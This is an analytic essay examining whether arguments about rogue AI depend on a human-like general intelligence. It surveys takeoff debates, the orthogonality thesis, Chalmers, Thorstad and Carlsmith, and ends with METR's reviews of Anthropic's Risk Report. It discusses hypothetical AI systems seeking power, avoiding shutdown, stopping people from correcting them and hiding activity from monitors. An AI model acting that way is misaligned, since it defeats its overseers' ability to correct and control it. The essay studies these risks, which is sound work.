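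Hanson also expected superintelligent machines to depend on vast amounts of content. Yudkowsky's best counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned Go without studying any human games and surpassed its predecessors. But Go has fixed rules, so a program can learn by playing itself millions of times. The AI systems with the broadest abilities learned from a large share of everything people have written.

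The record mostly supports Hanson's view that gains would spread between AI systems. Yudkowsky expected the systems to differ so much that an improvement to one would be hard to transfer to another. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they do in most technologies. Designs have largely converged on the Transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and other companies soon adopted. But companies now publish less about their methods, so the next such discovery may spread more slowly.

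The evidence is mixed on whether progress comes from a few large insights or many small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, asked how much computing power better methods save. They trained small Transformers and compared them with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one, so the Transformer's advantage grows with scale.

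Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the scale of 2023 models and estimated that the best methods of that year were 3,360 times as efficient as an LSTM. The switch to Transformers accounted for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text accounted for another 3.7. All the other changes they counted multiplied efficiency by only about 2.6. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest network had 29 million parameters, but it suggests that two innovations produced most of the gain.

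The Transformer's importance fits Yudkowsky's view that a few insights matter far more than the rest. But the Transformer shows that such an insight may not give its discoverers much of a lead. Its benefits increased with spending on hardware and everyone could use it, so it didn't let a small team overtake the world.

A small project can sometimes make up for a lack of hardware. Epoch AI reports that the final training run of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million processor-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took about 30.8 million on more powerful chips. But DeepSeek's most effective innovations work best at large scale. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computing power needed to match a given level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research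 Institute, which Yudkowsky helped to found.) If that is right, laboratories can improve very quickly without more hardware, but so can their rivals, which makes a lead harder to keep.

### An undiscovered core of intelligence

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in 2025 that scaling has distracted people from something much more powerful. He believes that there is a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that language models lack, and that companies are making up for its absence with huge amounts of computing power and engineering.

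Byrnes's evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons, and Byrnes thinks it runs more or less the same learning procedure throughout. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in a rather small genome. Yet people with brains of this one design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about how the cortex works, but nobody has turned one into a program that does what the cortex does.

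If researchers found the core, Byrnes expects the graphics chip in a single gaming computer could train a human-level AI from scratch. After the new method first did something impressive, superintelligence might take no more than thirty person-years of work, and perhaps almost none. One project could then take the world by surprise, even without a self-improving machine.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes looks for support in the history of language models. He estimates that better learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer and well-chosen settings for it, have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. For example, training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and costs $73 now, a 600-fold reduction. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better algorithms for 5, fitting the program to the hardware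 for 2.5, and better data for 8. He infers that people quickly get close to the best that a given method can do, so a new method might reach its full power soon after its discovery, without years of gradual improvement to warn people. Byrnes admits that this is weak evidence and says he is far from an expert on training these models.

The brain shows that a learning procedure can be compact, though the knowledge it acquires may not be. People take about twenty years to grow up, and they build rockets only because earlier generations left them mathematics, metallurgy and much else. The genome doesn't limit how much knowledge can be passed down this way. Byrnes replies that a machine could absorb this knowledge far faster than a child does. The machine would still depend on it, though, and Hanson could fairly ask how quickly it could acquire the parts that nobody has written down.

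Byrnes also asserts without argument that language models will never become superintelligent. He expected them to remain research aids, like search engines. That looks less likely now that systems built on them can take a small research project from the first idea to a finished paper. But Byrnes's test is whether an AI can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help.

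Some people hold a stronger view, that true generality is a distinct algorithm, which a mind either has or lacks. They think animals learn what a thing is and what to do about it together, through experience, while people can invent a new concept and immediately plan with it. For example, if you forgot everything about noughts and crosses, and someone told you the rules and gave you an hour to think, you would probably notice that the centre square is valuable before playing a single game, even in your head. A planning algorithm that accepts any concept would be a real threshold, in the way that a computer either can run every possible program or can't.

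Opponents reply that ordinary computers passed that threshold decades ago. Programmers have combined them with general planning methods many times, and no leap in ability followed. Animals also seem to form new abstractions and plan with them, so language and accumulated knowledge may be enough to explain the difference between us and chimpanzees. With a suitable harness, GPT-6 Astra can work out unfamiliar games without instructions. This further weakens the case for a threshold, because it suggests that the ability can come from extensive training. A threshold may still exist, but there is little evidence of one so far.

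### Drexler's services

The engineer Eric Drexler rejects Yudkowsky and Byrnes's picture of a single mind. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he suggests thinking of AI systems in terms of the services they provide, such as translation or image recognition. General intelligence would then be a collection of services broad enough to cover almost any task, including developing a new service when no existing one can do the job. A set of slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), describes how "comprehensive" replaces "general" in this model.

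Drexler argues that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. As AI advances, machines will take over more and more human tasks, including those that make up AI research, which will lead to further advances. This doesn't require a machine that rewrites itself, because one group of stable systems can build another. On this view, an explosion could happen even if no machine has a general-intelligence component.

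The model also separates learning from doing. A person does both with the same brain, but a company can collect experience from a fleet of self-driving cars, train a new driving program at headquarters and send it out to cars that do no learning of their own. A system could also have broad knowledge without broad ambitions. Drexler's main example is translation. A superb translator would need to know a great deal about history, chemistry and human psychology, but it could apply all of that to the bounded job of turning one text into another.

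Drexler doesn't claim that this makes AI safe, since the same services could help someone build a dangerous agent (a system that pursues goals by acting in the world) or give more power to people who already mean harm. But he thinks there would be little reason to build agents that freely change themselves, because services could do anything useful that such agents might do.

In a review four years later, *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler judged that his model still fitted reality quite well, although he had not anticipated anything like language models. Development and use have stayed separate, since most companies train a model centrally and then serve it to millions of people. But one broad model now provides many of the services, which makes it look more like the general system Drexler wanted to do without. He also seems to have underestimated the demand for agents.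 Many people would pay for a system that earns money for them with little supervision, and a translation service wouldn't meet that demand.

### Adding a whole model to other machinery

Companies now routinely use a harness to connect general-purpose models to other systems.

ARIA (2026), the British government's agency for high-risk research, describes a harness for scientific discovery called Albert. It divides the work among several roles. An explorer uses laboratory tools to make initial observations. A theorist reads the results so far and proposes hypotheses, some riskier than others, with experiments to test them. A director chooses which hypothesis to test next. The harness keeps a log of everything that happens and a separate store of knowledge. The cycle repeats until the system judges that it has found all the laws it was looking for.

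The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI and several universities, automates machine learning research in a similar way. It comes up with an idea, writes and runs the code to test it, and drafts a paper. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) reports that one of its papers passed peer review in 2025 at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. It was the first paper written entirely by AI to do so. The success was modest, because workshops accept papers more readily than their parent conferences and the team had submitted three. But the team achieved it by organising existing general-purpose models rather than building a new kind of mind.

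In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, Gemini models propose changes to computer code, a separate program tests and scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires. It also sped up part of the software that trains Gemini, reducing training time by 1 per cent. So a model has already helped, slightly, to improve the training of its successors.

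Robots are harder to connect, because a model trained mostly on text and pictures hasn't learned to control an arm. Google DeepMind built Gemini Robotics, also announced in 2025, by further training a general-purpose Gemini model to produce physical actions. A harness alone would not have been enough, but DeepMind didn't have to train a model from scratch.

These cases show that how general ability develops differs from how people put it to use. A surgeon's skill takes years to develop, depends on much of the brain and can't be removed and given to someone else, but a hospital can hire the surgeon within a week. Similarly, nobody has found a part of a model that contains its broad competence, but the whole model is a file, and an engineer can connect it to a laboratory, a bank account or a robot in anywhere from an afternoon to a few months.

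The ingredient argument does not account for this difference. Its second premise, that general intelligence is not an ingredient, is true of a model's internal workings. But the feared scenario requires only that a generally capable system control a powerful machine, and adding a complete model to the machine can make that happen.

### When one project could pull far ahead

A sudden local takeoff requires more than a model that can be connected to other systems. One project would also have to improve much faster than its rivals and keep them from copying its discoveries. A compact core of the kind Byrnes describes would make this fairly easy, because a small team could discover it, use it with few resources and keep it secret. If ability instead depends on huge training runs and a lot of data, the leading project will be large and conspicuous, and several others will probably be close behind.

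Even then, a large company's own models might speed up its research so much that the others couldn't keep up. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that improvements like the Transformer could support arguments for or against an explosion driven by software alone. If the best discoveries help only with more hardware, a project with a fixed supply of chips will soon have few gains left to find. But a company that already has an enormous supply might find large gains that nobody could have noticed in small experiments.

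### A thousand fast copies

A different argument is that a machine would surpass us almost as soon as it reasoned as well as we do, because it could think faster and copy itself. In a version of this argument, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that even an AI that only imitated human thinking could surpass us by running many instances in parallel and exchanging information between them very quickly.

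Suppose a project would take one person 10,000 days, and a thousand copies of an equally capable machine work on it, each at ten times human speed. They could finish in a day if all the work could be divided evenly among them and done at the same time. But suppose that in a tenth of the work, each step has to wait for the one before. Those 1,000 days of human work would take 100 days, however many copies there are. The copies could do the other 9,000 days of work in 0.9 days, so the whole project would take 100.9 days, which is about 99 times faster than one person.

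| Workers | Days needed | Speed compared with one person |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1,000 people | 1,009 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 copies at 10 times human speed | 100.9 | 99 |
| 1,000,000 copies at 10 times human speed | 100.001 | 100 |
| 1,000 copies at 100 times human speed | 10.09 | 991 |

Adding copies beyond the first thousand hardly speeds up the project, but making the copies faster helps a great deal. Some steps, such as waiting for cells to grow, take the same time however fast the copies think. If such steps take up 100 of the sequential days, a thousand copies at ten times human speed need about 191 days, which is only 52 times faster than one person. That would still be a very large advantage over a rival working at human speed, and it would apply to project after project.

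This advantage requires only that the whole system be software that people can copy and run quickly, not that general intelligence be a separate part. Language models meet that requirement, and a brain emulation would too. Hanson noted on Overcoming Bias that every competing project has the advantages of silicon over brains, so they can't explain how one project would get far ahead of the others.

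Machines needn't become superior to people instantly either. Language models were already fast and easy to copy when they were still worse than people at most things, so they have gained the advantage one task at a time. Copies of one model also tend to have the same blind spots, so a thousand of them may all make the same mistake.

### Understanding without aims

Some safety researchers hope for another kind of separation, between understanding the world and wanting to change it. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would only understand it. Their design has two main components. One generates theories that might explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. They argue that such a system could help scientists choose experiments and help researchers build more intelligent systems safely.

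The Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail for AI agents. Suppose an agent proposes to run a command on a company's servers, and the Scientist AI estimates a 2 per cent chance that the command will erase customer records. If the company allows a risk of at most 0.01 per cent, the guardrail blocks the command. The Scientist AI has no goal that depends on whether the command runs.

*The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the non-profit where Bengio's team works, argues that training assistants to please people teaches them to choose outputs for their effects, which can lead to flattery and unintended goals. LawZero therefore plans never to train its predictor to act in the world or play a part in a conversation. Predictions can also influence events, as when an election forecast changes how people vote. To avoid this, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen in an imagined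 world where the system doesn't exist.

LawZero holds that understanding of any depth can be "disentangled from preference" about how events turn out. Drexler's translator relies on the same idea. The orthogonality thesis gives that idea some support, because if intelligence doesn't determine a system's goals, a system with deep understanding needn't have dangerous ones. But the thesis doesn't show that training will produce a predictor with no goals. To predict what people and other AI systems will do, the predictor has to represent their goals, and its makers have to ensure that it doesn't adopt them.

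LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical argument that such an AI can be built. To cause serious harm despite a guardrail, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. According to the proof, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if such patterns are rare among the networks with which training begins and training never directly rewards them. The result depends on those assumptions, which researchers would have to check in real networks.

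Somebody could build an agent from even a perfectly disinterested predictor. A short program could query the predictor for the action most likely to make a company richer, carry out that action, report the result and repeat. LawZero's guarantees cover goals that arise inside the predictor but don't rule out this use. The complete system would pursue whatever goal the program's author had written into the query, even though the predictor would still have no goals of its own.

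## Which premises of the rogue-AI argument need a human-like general intelligence?

An agent built around a predictor would combine deep knowledge with whatever goal its author typed in. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis covers all such combinations. It is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal the agent pursues for its own sake.

A chess program makes the thesis plausible. It looks ahead, gives each position it might reach a score v, and makes the move with the best prospects. Replacing v with −v would reverse the program's goal, and it would use the same skill to get itself checkmated.

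The thesis concerns only what is possible. If it is true, a machine could be clever enough to overpower us without being wise enough not to. It doesn't imply that machines will get their goals at random, or that engineers can't give them good ones. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the thesis supports the rogue-AI argument only if the meaning of "intelligence" changes.

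### One word with two meanings

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it (the singularity claim).
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal (the orthogonality thesis).
3. So superintelligent AI puts humanity's survival at risk.

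Müller and Cannon think the singularity claim and the orthogonality thesis are both true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the singularity claim, they take it to mean a greater degree of the general intelligence humans have. People can step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing, so a superintelligence should be able to do that too. In the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental reasoning, which is finding effective ways to reach a given goal without questioning the goal. The conclusion doesn't follow if the word changes meaning between the premises, so they try to repair the argument by using one meaning throughout.

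Müller and Cannon begin with general intelligence, which makes the orthogonality thesis hard for them to believe. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to wonder whether it was a good use of a life, and stop. To save the thesis, its defenders would have to hold that a superintelligence couldn't reflect on its goals, wouldn't reflect on them, would never revise them, or would revise them without changing what it did. Müller and Cannon reject all four because people sometimes reflect on their goals, change them and act accordingly.

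Instrumental reasoning is instead a problem for the singularity claim. AlphaGo plays Go better than any person, but it threatens nobody because it can't consider anything beyond the board. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that can. It works out that it would play better with more computing power and a secure electricity supply, and that it can't play at all if someone switches it off. It might conclude that killing all humans is the safest way to reach its goal. Müller and Cannon reply that this computer is considering things outside the game, which is what they mean by general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out which battles are worth fighting. They see no reason why a machine that can think like the general wouldn't also ask whether chess matters.

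To illustrate the difficulty, they imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo. It is supposed to be able to think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, and to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off." But apparently it can't think that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that killing everyone would be bad. The line between these thoughts seems arbitrary to them.

Müller and Cannon also consider two assumptions that might help the argument. The first is that no goal is better than any other, so a machine could not discover a better one by reflecting. But people who warn of extinction could then call it bad only by their own standards, and they have not defended that view. The second is that the machine might see what is right but have no motivation to do it. This assumption would need a separate defence, and it would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary, since the danger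 would come from the missing motivation.

### Would a clever machine change its mind?

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks instrumental reasoning is enough for both premises. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal and sometimes would, but he denies that it would usually change the goal as a result.

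Suppose a machine's only final goal is to make paperclips, and it considers preserving ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would lead to. If keeping its goal would lead to a trillion paperclips and switching would lead to a million, it will keep its goal. Häggström allows for exceptions. For example, a stronger machine might threaten to destroy the first machine unless it switches to preserving ecosystems, and offer it a huge number of paperclips if it does. The first machine would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

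He also finds an ambiguity in the list of thoughts that the Go machine supposedly can't have. Calling a thought "accessible" may mean that the machine can consider it or that the machine can come to believe it. A superintelligence could consider any thought we can. Whether it would believe the thought depends partly on whether the thought is true, since greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to believe falsehoods. For example, if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the machine will correctly judge that killing everyone is not bad in itself, but if "bad" means "causes suffering", it can see that killing everyone is bad and not care.

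This answers the complaint that the line is arbitrary, because knowing that people disapprove of something is different from having a reason to avoid it. A good salesman may understand that a customer can't afford the car and still try to sell it.

Häggström is less convincing when he says that people change their goals because they are confused about what they want. A simpler explanation is that we want many things, so we can use some of our goals to criticise others. The sand-counter who gives up probably also wanted company, or relief from a sore back. If so, the human example shows how minds with several competing aims behave, but it doesn't show that intelligence by itself leads to better aims.

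The same explanation limits Häggström's own argument, which assumes a machine with one clear final goal. A language model trained on human writing and then on people's ratings may instead have a jumble of tendencies. The paperclip calculation doesn't predict what such a system would want after reflection. Häggström concedes that his reasoning is partly circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

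### What morality would have to be like

Häggström says reflection would save us only if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled it to act on them. Philosophers dispute all of these claims. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it, though he accepts that, if true, it would defeat most of his argument.

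Even the Tall Order might not protect people, because the true morality might not favour our survival. Bostrom considers the possibility that morality requires maximising pleasure. A perfectly moral superintelligence might then convert all the matter it could reach into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently, which is unlikely to be human brains. As a compromise, Bostrom suggests keeping the Milky Way for us and giving up the other galaxies.

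In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers connects this question with a dispute between David Hume, who thought reason doesn't determine what we value, and Immanuel Kant, who thought a fully rational being would be moral. Chalmers leans towards Hume but is not certain. He points out that if Kant is right, more intelligent machines may have better values, but it will also be harder for us to decide what those values are. We can't rely on a machine to keep its goals, even good ones, if it might discard them after enough thought.

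The possibility that any superintelligence would discover a morality that protects people lowers the estimated risk of catastrophe but doesn't eliminate it. If someone puts the chance of this at 30 per cent, and the risk of catastrophe otherwise at 10 per cent, their overall estimate is 7 per cent.

### Does the charge succeed?

In an online discussion with readers, the two philosophers conceded that their paper didn't rule out an existential risk from AI. They were arguing only that nobody had given a sound argument for one. They accepted that the argument might not require a superintelligence to be *certain* to escape control. They said they had no theory of how goals relate to one another, and asked whether the whole dispute relied on an unstated assumption about moral reasoning. One reader offered AIXI, the ideal agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale, as an example of vast intelligence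 with a fixed goal. The philosophers replied that AIXI doesn't count because it can't reason about its goals.

They also restated the argument to say that humanity is at risk if there is a realistic prospect of a single system that is out of human control and can have any goal. This version is more useful than the original because it doesn't depend on "intelligence" having the same meaning both times it is used. The remaining dispute is whether a system that is out of human control could also have any goal.

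The charge of equivocation therefore fails, but it exposes a gap in the argument. Someone who infers danger from the orthogonality thesis alone has moved from what is possible to what is likely, and they need evidence about the goals that training produces to justify that step. One goal that conflicts with human survival is enough, so they don't need to show that a superintelligence could have *any* goal.

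Critics who think the fear of rogue AI depends on imagining a human-like mind also can't easily use Müller and Cannon's objection. On Müller and Cannon's view, a machine that reflected on its goals as people do would probably be safer than one that didn't.

### An explosion without intelligence

The standard argument usually relies on an intelligence explosion to explain how a machine could get so far ahead of us. Critics who deny that intelligence is one measurable thing can object that there is no such quantity to increase. Chalmers answers them with a version of the explosion argument that doesn't mention intelligence.

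He replaces it with two capacities. The first, G, helps a system create other systems with more G. His example is skill at programming. The second, H, is something we care about, such as skill at science or the ability to take over the world. H has to rise if G rises far enough.

Chalmers also gives the argument in mathematical form. Let G(x) be how much of the capacity a system x has, and let G′(x) be the highest level of G in any system that x could create. The argument requires the following:

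- G′(us) > G(us), so we can create something with more G than we have.
- G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b) whenever a has more G than b, so a builder who is 10 per cent better can build something at least 10 per cent better. This has to hold for us and for each system in the chain that we start.
- For any level of H, there is a level of G beyond which every system in the chain has more H than that.

Suppose people have a G of 100 and can build a machine with a G of 110. That machine is 1.1 times as good a builder as we are, so it can build one with a G of at least 121, and so on. After 49 generations, G is more than a hundred times as high as ours, provided that nothing stops the machines from using their abilities. H may rise much more slowly, as long as it has no ceiling. The builders don't need to have H themselves if they can create systems that do, just as a programmer who plays chess badly can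 write a program that plays well.

Human beings are only the starting point in this version. The machines needn't share our strengths and weaknesses, and G could be quite a narrow skill. But the argument makes the substantial assumption that H rises with G. Chalmers admits that an explosion in programming skill might not bring much ability to solve social problems or wage war.

The argument also still requires a scale for G, and the choice matters. If G goes from 100 to 1,000 to 10,000, each generation is ten times as good as the last. On a logarithmic scale, the same machines score 2, 3 and 4, so the gains are 50 per cent and then 33 per cent, and the requirement of proportionate improvement fails. Chalmers makes this point about measures of intelligence and says that only measures close to our ordinary judgements are of interest. Looking at H instead could avoid some of the difficulty.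 If the machines end up able to break into any computer, it matters little which scale we use to measure the growth in their programming skill.

### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants that machines may have general intelligence and may approach the human level. He objects that nobody has given good reasons to expect their intelligence to keep growing for long enough to produce a singularity.

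Chalmers had already considered the possibility that a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. If we start from 100 again, the machines reach 110, 115.5 and 118.4, but they never get past about 121.4, even if they keep improving forever.

Thorstad expects something like this because researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where soon only the wary fish in deep water remain. Adjusted for inflation, every billion dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Thorstad thinks machines would face the same decline, since it comes from the problems rather than the researchers.

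Thorstad also finds Chalmers's evidence for proportionate growth very thin. Chalmers mainly observes that a fairly small difference in ability allowed Alan Turing to design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one moment in the history of computing, and an unusually favourable one, because the easy discoveries were still available. It is also not obvious that the machines Turing designed could design anything themselves.

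He also argues that anyone who predicts that machine intelligence will grow a thousandfold should explain what quantity they mean and why a thousand times as much of it would be so powerful. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

These are good reasons to doubt a long explosion, but falling returns don't rule one out, because the amount of research can also grow. Thorstad notes that chips kept doubling in capacity between 1971 and 2014 only because the effort behind them rose eighteenfold. A company whose researchers are software might raise its effort much faster. Suppose each improvement takes twice as much research as the one before. If each improvement also triples the company's rate of research, the next one will take only two-thirds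 as long. If it raises the rate by only half, the next one will take a third longer. A long explosion therefore depends on research growing faster than the difficulty of each improvement, and chips, electricity and slow experiments will limit how far research can grow.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says an independent group found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. The outside evidence is hard to judge. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, had access to a good deal of private information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. A doubling in one year is consistent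 with Chalmers's picture, but like the story about Turing, it covers only one short stretch of a curve. Extra staff and chips could also have contributed.

### Three properties instead of AGI

A machine could be dangerous without an explosion. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, puts less weight on self-improvement and on the idea that one system will come to dominate the world. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith considers systems with three properties:

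- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best people at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: the model it plans with is good enough to represent what would happen if it gained or lost power over people.

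AlphaGo is an agentic planner, but its model covers only the board, so it has no strategic awareness. A thermostat doesn't plan. Carlsmith states that the conditions don't require human-level AI, superintelligence or AGI, and notes that people sometimes use "AGI" to mean something like "the special sauce". The system may also consist of many smaller systems working together, with no single component that does the thinking.

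The argument then has six steps, each of which assumes the ones before it. By 2070:

1. People will be able to build such systems at an affordable cost.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive enough to use.
4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that do enormous harm, such as more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage.
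5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The step from planning to seeking power depends on instrumental reasoning. Money, computing power and continued operation are useful for almost any objective, so a system that understands this has a reason to acquire them. Carlsmith compares this with nuclear contamination to explain why it would be worse than an ordinary accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but a power-seeking system could make plans to stop the people trying to correct it.

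In 2021, Carlsmith gave the first step a probability of about 65 per cent and the whole argument about 5 per cent. He raised the second figure to more than 10 per cent a year later. The 2021 figures imply that the other five steps together had about an 8 per cent chance if people learned to build such systems. So most of his doubt was about what people and machines would do, rather than whether the machines were possible.

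A critic may suspect that Carlsmith's standard still requires general intelligence, since science, strategy and persuasion all draw on a wide range of knowledge, and strategic awareness requires a broad model of the world. Carlsmith admits that the standard is imprecise. He would prefer a much more general threshold, at which machines can do roughly any job better and more cheaply than people, though he doesn't think AI has to reach it to be dangerous.

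The suspicion is partly justified, because a system with all three properties would have to understand a great deal. But it could do so without having the same mix of abilities as a human, and researchers could check for that understanding without a single score. They could test whether the system finds software flaws that the best security experts miss, and whether its plans account for the possibility that someone will shut it down.

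### Which notions each premise needs

In the table below, "single scale" means a measure that gives each system a number, so that we can say how much more intelligent one is than another. "Separable part" means a distinct component that supplies general intelligence. The row on a decisive lead covers the stronger scenario that Bostrom and Yudkowsky have defended, in which one project suddenly gets far ahead of all the others.

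| Premise | Human profile | Single scale | Separable part | Instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard argument: a superintelligence could escape control | No | No, if it is better at everything that matters | No | Yes |
| Standard argument: it could have almost any goal | No | No | No | Yes |
| Bostrom and Yudkowsky: one project quickly gains a decisive lead | No | Yes, for claims about rates of growth | No, but a compact core would help | No |
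| Chalmers: better builders create still better builders | No | Yes, for one capacity | No | No |
| Chalmers: other capacities rise as well | No | No, an order is enough | No | No |
| Carlsmith: people can and will build systems with the three properties | No | No | No | Yes |
| Carlsmith: some of them will seek power | No | No | No | Yes |
| Carlsmith: humanity will permanently lose power | No | No | No | Yes |
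| Carlsmith: this will be a catastrophe | No | No | No | No |

No premise requires a human profile. Müller and Cannon might dispute the entry for escaping control, since they think a machine that can consider the wider picture will also reflect on its goals as we do. But if they are right, such a machine might not be dangerous, and it wouldn't follow that the danger requires a machine like us.

The assumption that intelligence can be measured on a single scale matters most for claims about how machine intelligence will grow, so the objections of critics such as Kelly and Hanson are strongest against those claims. The fear that a machine will be better than any person at hacking, planning and deception doesn't depend on that assumption.

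Instrumental reasoning appears in more rows than any other notion and is the best understood of the four. A chess program already does it in a small way. Critics who want to show that the fear of rogue AI has no definite object would do better to attack the idea that a machine can have goals, which is a dispute about desire rather than general intelligence.

### Danger without generality

A system without general intelligence might still be superhuman in a few decisive fields and poor at most other things. For example, it might be better at hacking than any person but very bad at judging character. Many of today's systems are uneven in roughly this way, though usually with less dangerous combinations of abilities.

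Such a system's weaknesses would give people a chance to stop it, but only if someone could find and exploit them in time. The ordinary players who beat OpenAI Five at Dota 2 found its blind spots, but they could lose as many games as they liked while looking. People defending a power grid might not get a second attempt.

A system could also get help with what it does badly by hiring people for physical work or using other AI systems. Carlsmith's definition allows for this, since a group of systems can jointly have the three properties even if no single system has all three. A hacking system that doesn't understand human motives would be more dangerous if it could consult a language model that does.

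Some gaps in a system's abilities would leave it unable to go rogue. A superb hacking program without planning or strategic awareness could do immense damage, either as a weapon or by accident, but it won't copy itself elsewhere because it has worked out that its operators are about to shut it down.

Müller and Cannon accept this more limited danger, concluding that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage, perhaps on a catastrophic scale, if people design it or use it badly. They add that the problem of control would then take "a very different shape". That is true of a machine that can't consider anything beyond its task, but it is less clear for their improved AlphaGo, which can already think of robbing a bank, avoiding the off switch, dominating the world and killing everyone. A machine that acted on those thoughts would be a rogue AI whether or not we called it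 generally intelligent. They doubt that a machine could have those thoughts without reflecting on its goals, but a machine that reflected on its goals might still keep them.

Leaving out generality makes the worst outcomes harder to argue for. Thorstad thinks arguments like Carlsmith's have difficulties that Bostrom's avoids. If powerful systems emerge slowly, rivals have time to compete with them and people have time to respond. If the systems have ordinary powers such as hacking and persuasion, proponents have to explain how those powers would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad points out that even deliberately using every existing nuclear weapon would probably not cause an existential catastrophe. And if the danger is distant, later generations may be better able to deal with it.

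The last of these obstacles seems smaller than it did when he wrote, since AI systems now do much of the work at the companies that build them, but the others remain. A machine that is superhuman in three fields is a definite thing to fear, but much more would have to happen before humans lost control, and the details of how it would happen matter.

### Judging a real system

People who assess current models already work this way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight claims about the danger from misaligned models, meaning models with aims their makers did not intend, and none of the eight is about whether a model is an AGI. The company claimed, among other things, that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe misalignment was unlikely to have gone unnoticed throughout a model's behaviour, and that its safeguards would probably prevent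 much of the harm.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at METR, reviewed this part of the case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models in July had indeed been low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards or to its success in training the models to have good aims. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but asked for no redactions.

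Anthropic's claim about covert abilities depends on what the models can't yet do, so the company will have to defend it again as the models improve. In June, METR (2026) looked for such limits by testing Claude Mythos 5, one of the models the report covers, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.

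The margin of safety appeared smaller by November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low for the models Anthropic had in mid-July, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Terms such as "misalignment" and "covert abilities" are somewhat vague too, and a sceptic could object to them as Mueller objects to "AGI". But evaluators can break these terms, unlike "AGI", into specific things to test, such as whether a model can complete a research project alone or hide what it is doing from a monitor. The more pressing problem in June was that METR's 38 tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do. METR said it would have to develop harder ones.

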